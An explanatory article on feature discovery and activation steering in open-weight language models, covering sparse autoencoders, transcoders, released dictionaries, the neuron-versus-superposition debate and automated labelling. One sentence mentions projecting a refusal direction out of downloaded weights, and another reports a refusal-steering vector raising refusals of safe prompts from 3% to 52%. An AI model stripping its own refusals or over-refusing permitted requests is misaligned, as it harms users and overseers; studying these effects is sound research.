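# Automated feature discovery and activation steering in open-weight language models

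## Activations, features and open weights

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of every word or word fragment that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. While the model processes a text, it also computes other numbers, called activations, which are different for every text. Some patterns in the activations match things a person would recognise, such as a language, a topic or a mistake in code. Feature discovery is the search for such patterns. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs, in order to change the output without changing the weights. Software now does much of the searching. One program learns candidate patterns, and language models describe and test them. Discovery and steering both require access to the inside of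 a model, so much of the work uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most later work on steering assumes the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A model given the text "The colour of the bridge is" splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. For the last token, "is", this vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

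Each layer adds two things. The attention part moves information between tokens: it takes something from the stream of one token and adds it to the stream of another, so that the stream at "is" can come to hold information from "colour" and "bridge". The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token alone. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, puts each result through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero, and adds the outcome to the stream. The units in the middle of this step are the model's neurons. Each neuron has its own activation and a fixed output vector, and what it adds to the stream is the one multiplied by the other. Layer by layer, then:

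new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at "is" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. "Red" might get 0.4 and "grey" 0.1. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. (Real models also rescale the stream before each layer uses it, a complication that Elhage and colleagues mostly set aside.)

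Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds halfway through the model therefore reaches all the later layers, just as the model's own additions do. The stream also carries the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have written to the stream.

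### Measuring a direction and adding to it

A vector can be pictured as an arrow, and a direction is the way the arrow points. Shrink the stream to two numbers and suppose that the activation at some token is h = (3, 1). Suppose also that the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1, goes with text about bridges. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how much of d is present:

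h · d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

To steer, add the direction, multiplied by a steering strength α. With α = 2:

h + 2d = (3 + 1.2, 1 + 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6)

The new reading along d is 4.2 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 4.6, exactly 2 higher than before. The reading along a direction at right angles to d, such as (−0.8, 0.6), stays at −1.8. Readings along other directions change too, even if this was not intended. Along (1, 0), for example, the reading rises from 3 to 4.2. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of dimensions. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used these two operations for most of the methods they tested in *AXBENCH*, a large comparison of steering methods.

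A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. For a linear probe, the researcher collects activations h from texts with and without the property, then fits a vector w so that the dot product h · w is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued what information, grammatical and otherwise, they could extract from each layer.

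A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model's later computation uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates these two claims, which papers often treat as one. Only an intervention, which changes the activation and checks the output, can support the second claim. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be present under a different description from the one the probe tests. The survey describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% in the fourth of the model's seven layers.

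*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a further, mathematical reason not to treat a probe and a steering direction as the same thing. Doubling the first number in every activation, and adjusting the weights to compensate, leaves a model's outputs unchanged. The steering direction (0.6, 0.8) must then become (1.2, 0.8) to have the same effect as before, while a probe with the same entries must become (0.3, 0.8) to give the same readings. The two vectors were identical but now point in different directions, so a direction that detects a feature well does not necessarily steer the model well.

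### Two hypotheses about features

In current usage, a feature is a unit or direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text or of the model's behaviour. The field has never had a precise definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively settles on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

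The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. An activation is then a sum,

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly the feature is present. Early encouragement came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Even that evidence depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

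The hypothesis is false if it means that every feature is a direction. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. The weaker claim that some features are directions is well supported but almost impossible to refute, because a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, and the results they collect support this. In two open-weight models, the relation between a country and its capital had a linear form, but the relation between a company and its chief executive did not. The linear relations tended to be those whose terms often occurred together in the training data. Steering only requires that the feature being steered is a direction, which can be tested.

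Superposition is a separate hypothesis about why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neurons are the natural place to look for single features, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually. The residual stream has no such natural axes, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, and leave all the outputs unchanged. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions exactly at right angles to one another, but it has room for exponentially many that are nearly so.

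Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave each of the two most important its own axis and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

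This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring points of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their directions have a dot product of about 0.31. If a feature and its neighbour both have the value 1, the dot product gives 1.31 for each. Such errors are tolerable when features are rarely active. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, then a feature that is present is the only one active about two-thirds of the time, and the nonlinear step can filter out small false readings. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reports that an exponential number of features can be both stored and read, provided that few are active at once. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the width required depends on how the features are read. A single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active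 features, whereas sparse optimisation, which takes more computation, needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

None of this establishes that large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis that researchers have recently disputed. The hypothesis has still had a large practical influence, because if features outnumber neurons, researchers cannot separate them by inspecting neurons one at a time and have to look for directions that span many neurons. The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

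### What the weights allow

A company's website or API returns a model's text, sometimes with a few output probabilities. The residual stream exists only on the company's machines. To read or change it, a researcher has to either run the model from its weights and insert code between two layers, or use a host that runs the model and exposes its activations.

Recording and changing a model's activations takes modest engineering when its weights are available. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) loaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with a standard software library, then altered it to save the activations at a chosen layer and to add a vector there during later runs. Computing one steering vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

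Open release also lets other people repeat an experiment on exactly the same model or publish tools for it. Anyone who has the weights can also remove directions from the model's activations. Yao and colleagues discuss a well-known experiment in which researchers found a direction for refusal and projected it out. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company that released them cannot withdraw them as it could a hosted model.

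### From "Love" minus "Hate" to the Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers were changing activations to control text by 2020, but the early methods needed a separately trained classifier or a new optimisation for each steering vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from just two prompts. They subtracted a model's activations for "Hate" from its activations for "Love" at one layer, then added a multiple of the result while the model continued another text. After "I hate you because", the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model whose residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. On another model, a steering vector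 lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

Panickssery and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition, which replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs. They tested it on seven behaviours, with uneven results. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (acceptance of correction and change) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise, from 0.63 to 0.60.

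In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended the method to a commercial model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model replied as if it were the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in code, and increasing its value made the model produce an error message for a correct program.

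Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the features simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of a random subset of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. This is good evidence that the learned directions differ from neurons, and the steering shows that some of them affect the output. Neither result shows that the directions are the units in which the model computes, and Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for judging this. They also caution that they have not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

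The public could talk to the steered model for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This was the narrowest form of hosted access, because Anthropic chose the feature and the strength, and visitors saw only the replies. Outsiders could not repeat the work because Anthropic kept the weights private and did not disclose even the model's size in the research paper.

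These early demonstrations are a poor guide to the field's present state. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that prompting beat every steering method they tested on two of Google's open-weight Gemma models, and that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple difference between average activations. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still describes steering as "often brittle and unreliable".

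### The order of work

A feature discovery and steering project now has six steps. The researcher chooses the units to search, which may be neurons or learned directions, and labels them in plain language. The researcher then finds the unit relevant to the behaviour being studied, intervenes on it, and measures the effects, including any damage. The last step is to use the intervention to evaluate or control a model.

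AI agents can already carry out part of this sequence. In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and a set of 131,072 learned features from one layer of the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents wrote test texts, looked at which features became active, and submitted one feature. The researchers then added that feature's direction to the activations and compared the output with that of an unsteered run and a run steered with a random direction of the same size. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at distinguishing texts about the concept from lookalikes, close to the 98.9 scored by features that experts had picked. The best agent scored 31.5 at steering, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

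## Choosing what to search: learned dictionaries or neurons

The first decision in a project is which units to search. A researcher can search the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which somebody has to train and which only approximates the model's activations, or avoid both problems by searching the model's own neurons. For years most of the field considered individual neurons too muddled to interpret, so nearly all the public tools are dictionaries. In October and November 2026 several researchers argued that this was a mistake.

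### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the columns make up the dictionary. The dictionary's width is the number of columns, commonly 8 to 64 times the length of x.

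Training means recording activations from a large amount of text and adjusting the matrices to lower a loss. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on Google's current dictionaries, give the basic version:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. In the second, ‖f‖₀ (called L0) is the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the SAE could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, and no single feature would need to correspond to anything recognisable. The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, so researchers can only hope that the short description that minimises it is also one a person can understand.

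Take the activation from the previous section, x = (3, 1), and a dictionary of four features with the constants set to zero:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Score for (3, 1) | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.7) | 2.3 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.1) | 1.1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−0.3, 1) | 0.1 | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3 | (−1, 0) |

The simplest choice of σ, called ReLU, turns negative scores into zero, which leaves f = (2.3, 1.1, 0.1, 0). The decoder then computes

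x̂ = 2.3 × (1, 0) + 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (2.96, 0.98)

with a squared error of 0.002. Dropping feature 3 gives (2.96, 0.88) and raises the error to 0.016. But if λ is 0.1, the total loss falls from 0.302 to 0.216, so training favours the shorter description.

Feature 2's direction is the one that went with text about bridges. The dot product of (3, 1) with that direction was 2.6, but the encoder's score is only 1.1. The score is lower because much of (3, 1) lies along feature 1, which overlaps with feature 2, and the encoder's weights count the shared part only once. Each feature therefore has two vectors. Researchers use its row of the encoder to detect it and its column of the decoder to steer.

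SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early ones used ReLU and penalised the sum of the feature activations, which discourages large values as well as numerous ones. TopK SAEs keep the K highest scores for each token and zero the rest. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and zero any score below it. In the example, TopK with K = 2 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 both drop feature 3. For a weak activation such as (0.4, 0.2), the scores are 0.26, 0.22, 0.08 and −0.4, so TopK still keeps two features but JumpReLU keeps none. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained with TopK and then replaced it with a threshold, so that a feature would not drop out merely because others were stronger.

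Wide dictionaries tend to break general features into fragments. Matryoshka training addresses this by requiring the first few thousand features to rebuild the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full width. The early features have to stay general because they must rebuild the activation without the later ones. According to Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), this technique helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and corrects certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. However, the technical paper lists whether it cures the fragmentation as an open problem.

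### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Its input x is the residual stream just before the MLP. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where MLP(x) is what the layer adds to the stream and ŷ is the transcoder's output, while again keeping f sparse. The transcoder therefore approximates a step of the computation, rather than describing the contents of an activation at one point as an SAE does.

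This makes transcoders useful for tracing how one feature leads to another. With attention patterns held fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear, so a single weight describes it. Tracing the same connection through the original MLP would involve its nonlinear functions. A skip transcoder adds a term, Sx, where S is a learned matrix. This term captures the linear part of the MLP's computation, and the features cover the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding it improved the approximation.

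Some features seem to spread over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders try to capture them by letting a feature in one layer contribute to the outputs of later layers as well. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and Google trained them only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models. Steering more often uses an SAE on the residual stream, because its directions can be added directly to the stream.

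### The released dictionaries

Most users download a dictionary instead of training one. Google's Gemma Scope 2 is the largest release. Alibaba's Qwen Team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for its own models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from another Alibaba group, presents Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a set of dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3. Llama Scope comes from Fudan University. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, released two dictionaries for Meta's Llama chat models.

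| Release | Models | Positions | Width | Training text | Base or chat | Cost or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer: residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | Google's pretraining mix, plus chats for the chat models | Both | About 110 petabytes stored; over 1 trillion parameters |
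| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer: residual stream | 32K to 128K | Alibaba's pretraining data | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B | About 250 billion parameters |
| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer: the same four as Gemma Scope 2 | 32K and 128K | SlimPajama (public) | Base | About 170 billion parameters |
| Goodfire (2024–25) | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One layer each (19 and 50) | At least 65,280 for the 70B model | LMSYS-Chat-1M (public chats) | Chat | About 1 billion parameters for the 70B model |
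| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Every layer: residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; for 8B, the residual stream at layers 0–8 | 16K and 65K | FineWeb-Edu (public), 5 to 9 billion tokens per model | Chat | 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs |

(Google published its own totals. The other parameter counts follow from the widths, layers and stream sizes. The cards for Goodfire's dictionaries do not give a width, but Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature, numbers the 70B set up to at least 65,279, counting from zero.)

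Few groups train full sets of dictionaries because the sets are so large. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, and Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for it have 81,920 features per layer. The encoder and decoder together have about 840 million parameters for one layer and 54 billion for all 64, twice as many as the model itself. Alibaba trained this full set twice, at two levels of sparsity.

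Where a dictionary is trained determines what a user can learn from it. A dictionary for the residual stream covers everything the model has computed up to that point, but it doesn't show which part of the model supplied a feature. Dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs can separate the contributions of those two parts. There is no general rule about which position an SAE approximates best. The usual test is to replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. McDougall and colleagues found that predictions worsened most at the residual stream in Gemma 3, while He and colleagues at Alibaba found that they worsened most at the attention outputs in Qwen3.

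A user who studies refusals or flattery will usually want a dictionary for the chat model. Google made its chat dictionaries by further training the base ones on the Gemma models' replies to real users' prompts. Earlier experiments cited by McDougall and colleagues suggest that most features carry over from base to chat models, so Qwen-Scope's base dictionaries may still be useful on Qwen's chat models. Qwen3-Instruct SAE covers chat models but was trained on educational web pages. It still contains a usable refusal feature. Adding this feature in the 4B model raised refusals of unsafe prompts in one test set from 68.5% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%. The paper promised the weights "in the coming months", so a user may want to check that they are available before planning around this set.

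When the training text is public, other groups can retrain a dictionary and check whether the same features appear. This isn't possible with the Google and Qwen-Scope sets, except for the chat part of Google's data. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model because they were harmful or never active. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. A safety researcher who can't find such a feature in these dictionaries therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it, though Goodfire offers the removed features to safety researchers on request.

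The best width and sparsity for a dictionary depend on its purpose. On Gemma 3, wider dictionaries and more active features gave better approximations without making features much harder to interpret. However, McGrath and colleagues found narrower and sparser dictionaries better for steering, and expect broader ones to be better for classifying text. They report this from experience, not from a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the dictionary with the lowest error may not be the best one for steering.

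### Dead, split and unstable features

A dead feature is one that never becomes active, like most of those in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Dead features can be found by running a few million tokens through the model and counting how often each feature is active. Newer training methods have largely solved the problem. Qwen-Scope added a small extra loss to keep features in use. In *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues began training with as many active features as the residual stream has dimensions, then reduced the number to its final value, K, over the first tenth of the run. The same count also identifies features that are active on almost every token. Google penalised such features during training and ended with none active on more than 10% of tokens.

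Splitting is harder to notice. A feature for bridges in a small dictionary may become separate features for suspension bridges, railway bridges and the Golden Gate Bridge in a larger one. In a related fault, absorption, the general feature remains but misses some cases. For example, it stays at zero on text about the Golden Gate Bridge because the specific feature already covers that text. The user sees a feature whose examples all look right but which misses obvious cases, or a steering direction that changes only part of a behaviour. On Qwen3-1.7B's attention outputs, He and colleagues at Alibaba found that a dictionary of 65K features recovered the model's performance less consistently than one of 16K with the same number of active features. They suspect that splitting and absorption are the cause, but did not test for them.

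A feature is unstable if it appears in one training run but not in the next. To check for this, a user can look for a close match to the feature's direction in a dictionary trained from a different random seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes such repeats for one combination of width and sparsity at selected layers. Elsewhere, the user can compare dictionaries with neighbouring settings, such as Qwen-Scope's dictionaries with 50 and 100 active features at the same layer. A feature present in both is a safer basis for an experiment, although this check would not detect a flaw in the training data that both dictionaries share.

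Even a good dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of dictionary quality. Interest in improving SAEs has declined at the laboratories that helped popularise them. Google's team says it is now more excited about using existing designs than about new ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models fully into components and towards safety work aimed at results within about 18 months.

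### What a neuron computes

Neurons avoid several of these problems because there is no second model to train. In most current open-weight models they are SwiGLU neurons, which differ from the simple ones described earlier in having two input vectors. For a stream x, already rescaled, the activation of one neuron is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the neuron adds a × w to the stream. The vector g is its gate, u is its second input vector and w is its fixed output vector. Suppose that g · x = 2 and u · x = −1.5. SiLU(2) is 1.76, so a = −2.64, and the neuron pushes the stream in the direction opposite to w. If g · x were −3, SiLU would give −0.14 and the neuron would add very little. The gate mostly controls whether the neuron acts, and the second input controls which way it pushes. Because the two signs can do different work, researchers often examine each sign,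 or pole, separately.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", although the inputs seem unrelated. The neuron's automatic label, which is based on the texts that activate it, does not include "John".

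### Testing whether neurons are readable

Some of the older evidence against neurons came from a questionable comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work compared SAE features with the entries of the MLP's output vector. The MLP's last matrix computes each of these entries by summing over all the neurons. The paper instead uses the activations of the neurons themselves.

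They tested how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the units by estimated influence, kept the top ones, replaced the others with their average values, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Using neurons instead of MLP outputs made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with SAE features, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. In a second task, where the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons corresponded to the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer. The grammar test is a favourable case because it uses short template sentences, but it shows that neuron explanations need not be far longer than SAE explanations.

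In November, Goodfire made a broader claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts for every token, the model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

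They next traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron's strong activations and which later parts use the neuron's output, then grouped the cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the others, but some were still polysemantic.

In the prediction tests, AI agents experimented on a neuron and described it, and another model worked from the description alone. That model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In the hardest test, the researchers deleted the neuron and substituted activations that the model had predicted token by token. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

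These are strong results for neurons, which the field had largely dismissed, but comparing with random text is a lenient test. A description such as "text about Colorado" will distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to something narrower. Comparing with closely similar texts would be a stricter test. The description and simulation results also concern the activations that are easiest to describe.

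The sparsity figure also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated that test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one needs to keep the rise in its loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models have ordinary MLPs without experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above Goodfire's 7.8%. The number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold over the same range, so a researcher has more neurons to read in a larger model even though the share is smaller. Even in Goodfire's model, 7.8% amounts to 320 neurons per layer. A Qwen-Scope SAE gives a shorter description, because its dictionary allows only 50 or 100 features, but those features are not the model's own parts, as neurons are.

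### Cammarata's case against superposition

The Goodfire paper is a companion to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, published in October 2026. Cammarata helped find some of the first examples of polysemantic neurons, and he argues in the essay that the field, himself included, misread them.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026) in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article, is that the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. In another early example, a car detector's output seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. Under superposition, later neurons should recover the car from that combination, but Cammarata now reports that none of them uses it.

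He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been interpretable, but he judges 99–100% of those in the new version easy to interpret. He then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

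Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models grow by what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began as a detector for the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call it an arbitrary mixture. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used an older model and weaker tools.

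The percentages deserve some caution. Cammarata himself says they depend on how much weak activations count and on what is regarded as a single thing. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Hilton's objection can be true even if Cammarata's figures are right, because someone can know what each part of a model represents without understanding how the parts work together.

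### Neurons against trained tools

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published two posts on neurons in November 2026. The first is mainly about what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

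In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a task without labelled examples. The selection relied on the passages that activated each neuron most, an automatically generated description of the neuron, and a readout of what its output vector contributes. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering by adding the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The post also used neurons to audit finetuned and "unlearned" models.

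For detection, a user with a few hundred labelled examples is better off training a probe, and one with none can start with neurons. The steering result means less than it seems to, because prompting beat every trained steering method in the large comparison by Wu and colleagues. Neurons perform similarly to a learned dictionary without the need to train one, and they are available for every layer of any open-weight model as soon as it is released.

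### The reply from the superposition side

Readable neurons would not disprove superposition. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons. It can also exist where there are no neurons.

Far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. If each neuron had its own meaning, the stream would therefore have to hold those meanings in superposition. The output vectors would then form a very wide dictionary that requires no extra training, though it would omit whatever attention contributes. A neuron's activation can be read exactly, but adding its output vector to the stream still disturbs readings of other features, as adding any steering direction does.

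Another part of the reply is that a feature spread thinly over 50 neurons could be weak in each of them, so a test that deletes weak activations would delete the feature. Many features that interest safety researchers are rare, and an average loss can easily hide their deletion. Suppose a feature matters on one token in 10,000, and deleting it doubles the loss there. If the loss on that token was typical, the average rises by 0.01%. A rise of 2.9% could therefore reflect the loss of 290 such features, or far more if the damage to each is smaller.

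There is also direct evidence against neurons from one image model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. This is weak evidence about a 2026 language model, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and Cammarata's retraining experiment suggests that the architecture of old image models made their neurons unnecessarily hard to read.

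Whichever units a researcher picks, a direction's meaning may change with its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. A direction's label therefore does not guarantee what adding it will do. However, Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they are not evidence that ordinary features behave this way.

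### An experiment that would separate the two views

Both sides now accept that concepts often involve several neurons. They disagree about whether the things a single neuron combines are related. As Cammarata describes superposition, a neuron combines unrelated things merely because they rarely interfere with each other, and many arrangements are almost equally good. He argues instead that the things are related, even where the relation is hard to see.

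One could test these accounts by training the same small language model many times on the same text, varying the number of neurons and the random starting values. If superposition is right, neurons in a narrower MLP should have more unrelated jobs, and the jobs that share a neuron should change with the starting values. If recursive generalisation is right, the neurons should be broader but coherent, and similar groupings should recur across starting values. Judges could rate how closely pairs of jobs are related without knowing whether each pair came from one neuron or two. If pairs from the same neuron score no higher than the others, the grouping is arbitrary. Cammarata's image models span a 300-fold range of sizes, but they don't test the effect of starting values, and he judged the neurons knowing what he hoped to find.

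To test the weak activations separately, a researcher would choose a few hundred rare concepts in advance, delete only the weak activations, and measure the loss on the tokens where each concept matters. If that loss barely rises, the strong activations of single neurons carry nearly all the information about these concepts, and a dictionary adds little. If it rises sharply while the average loss barely changes, the model was storing the concepts across many neurons, and reading neurons one at a time would miss them.

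## Labelling features automatically and testing the labels

A dictionary or a layer of neurons is a list of numbered units, often tens of thousands per layer, with no description of what each one responds to. No person could read examples for all of them, so language models write the labels, and separate language model runs test them. The tests vary in strictness, and most check only when a feature is active, not how it affects the output.

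### From activating texts to a label

OpenAI researchers introduced the usual method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source version for SAE features. The software runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marks the active tokens and lists how strong each activation was. An explainer model, here Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a short description. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than Llama's, and both scored about as well as labels written by a person.

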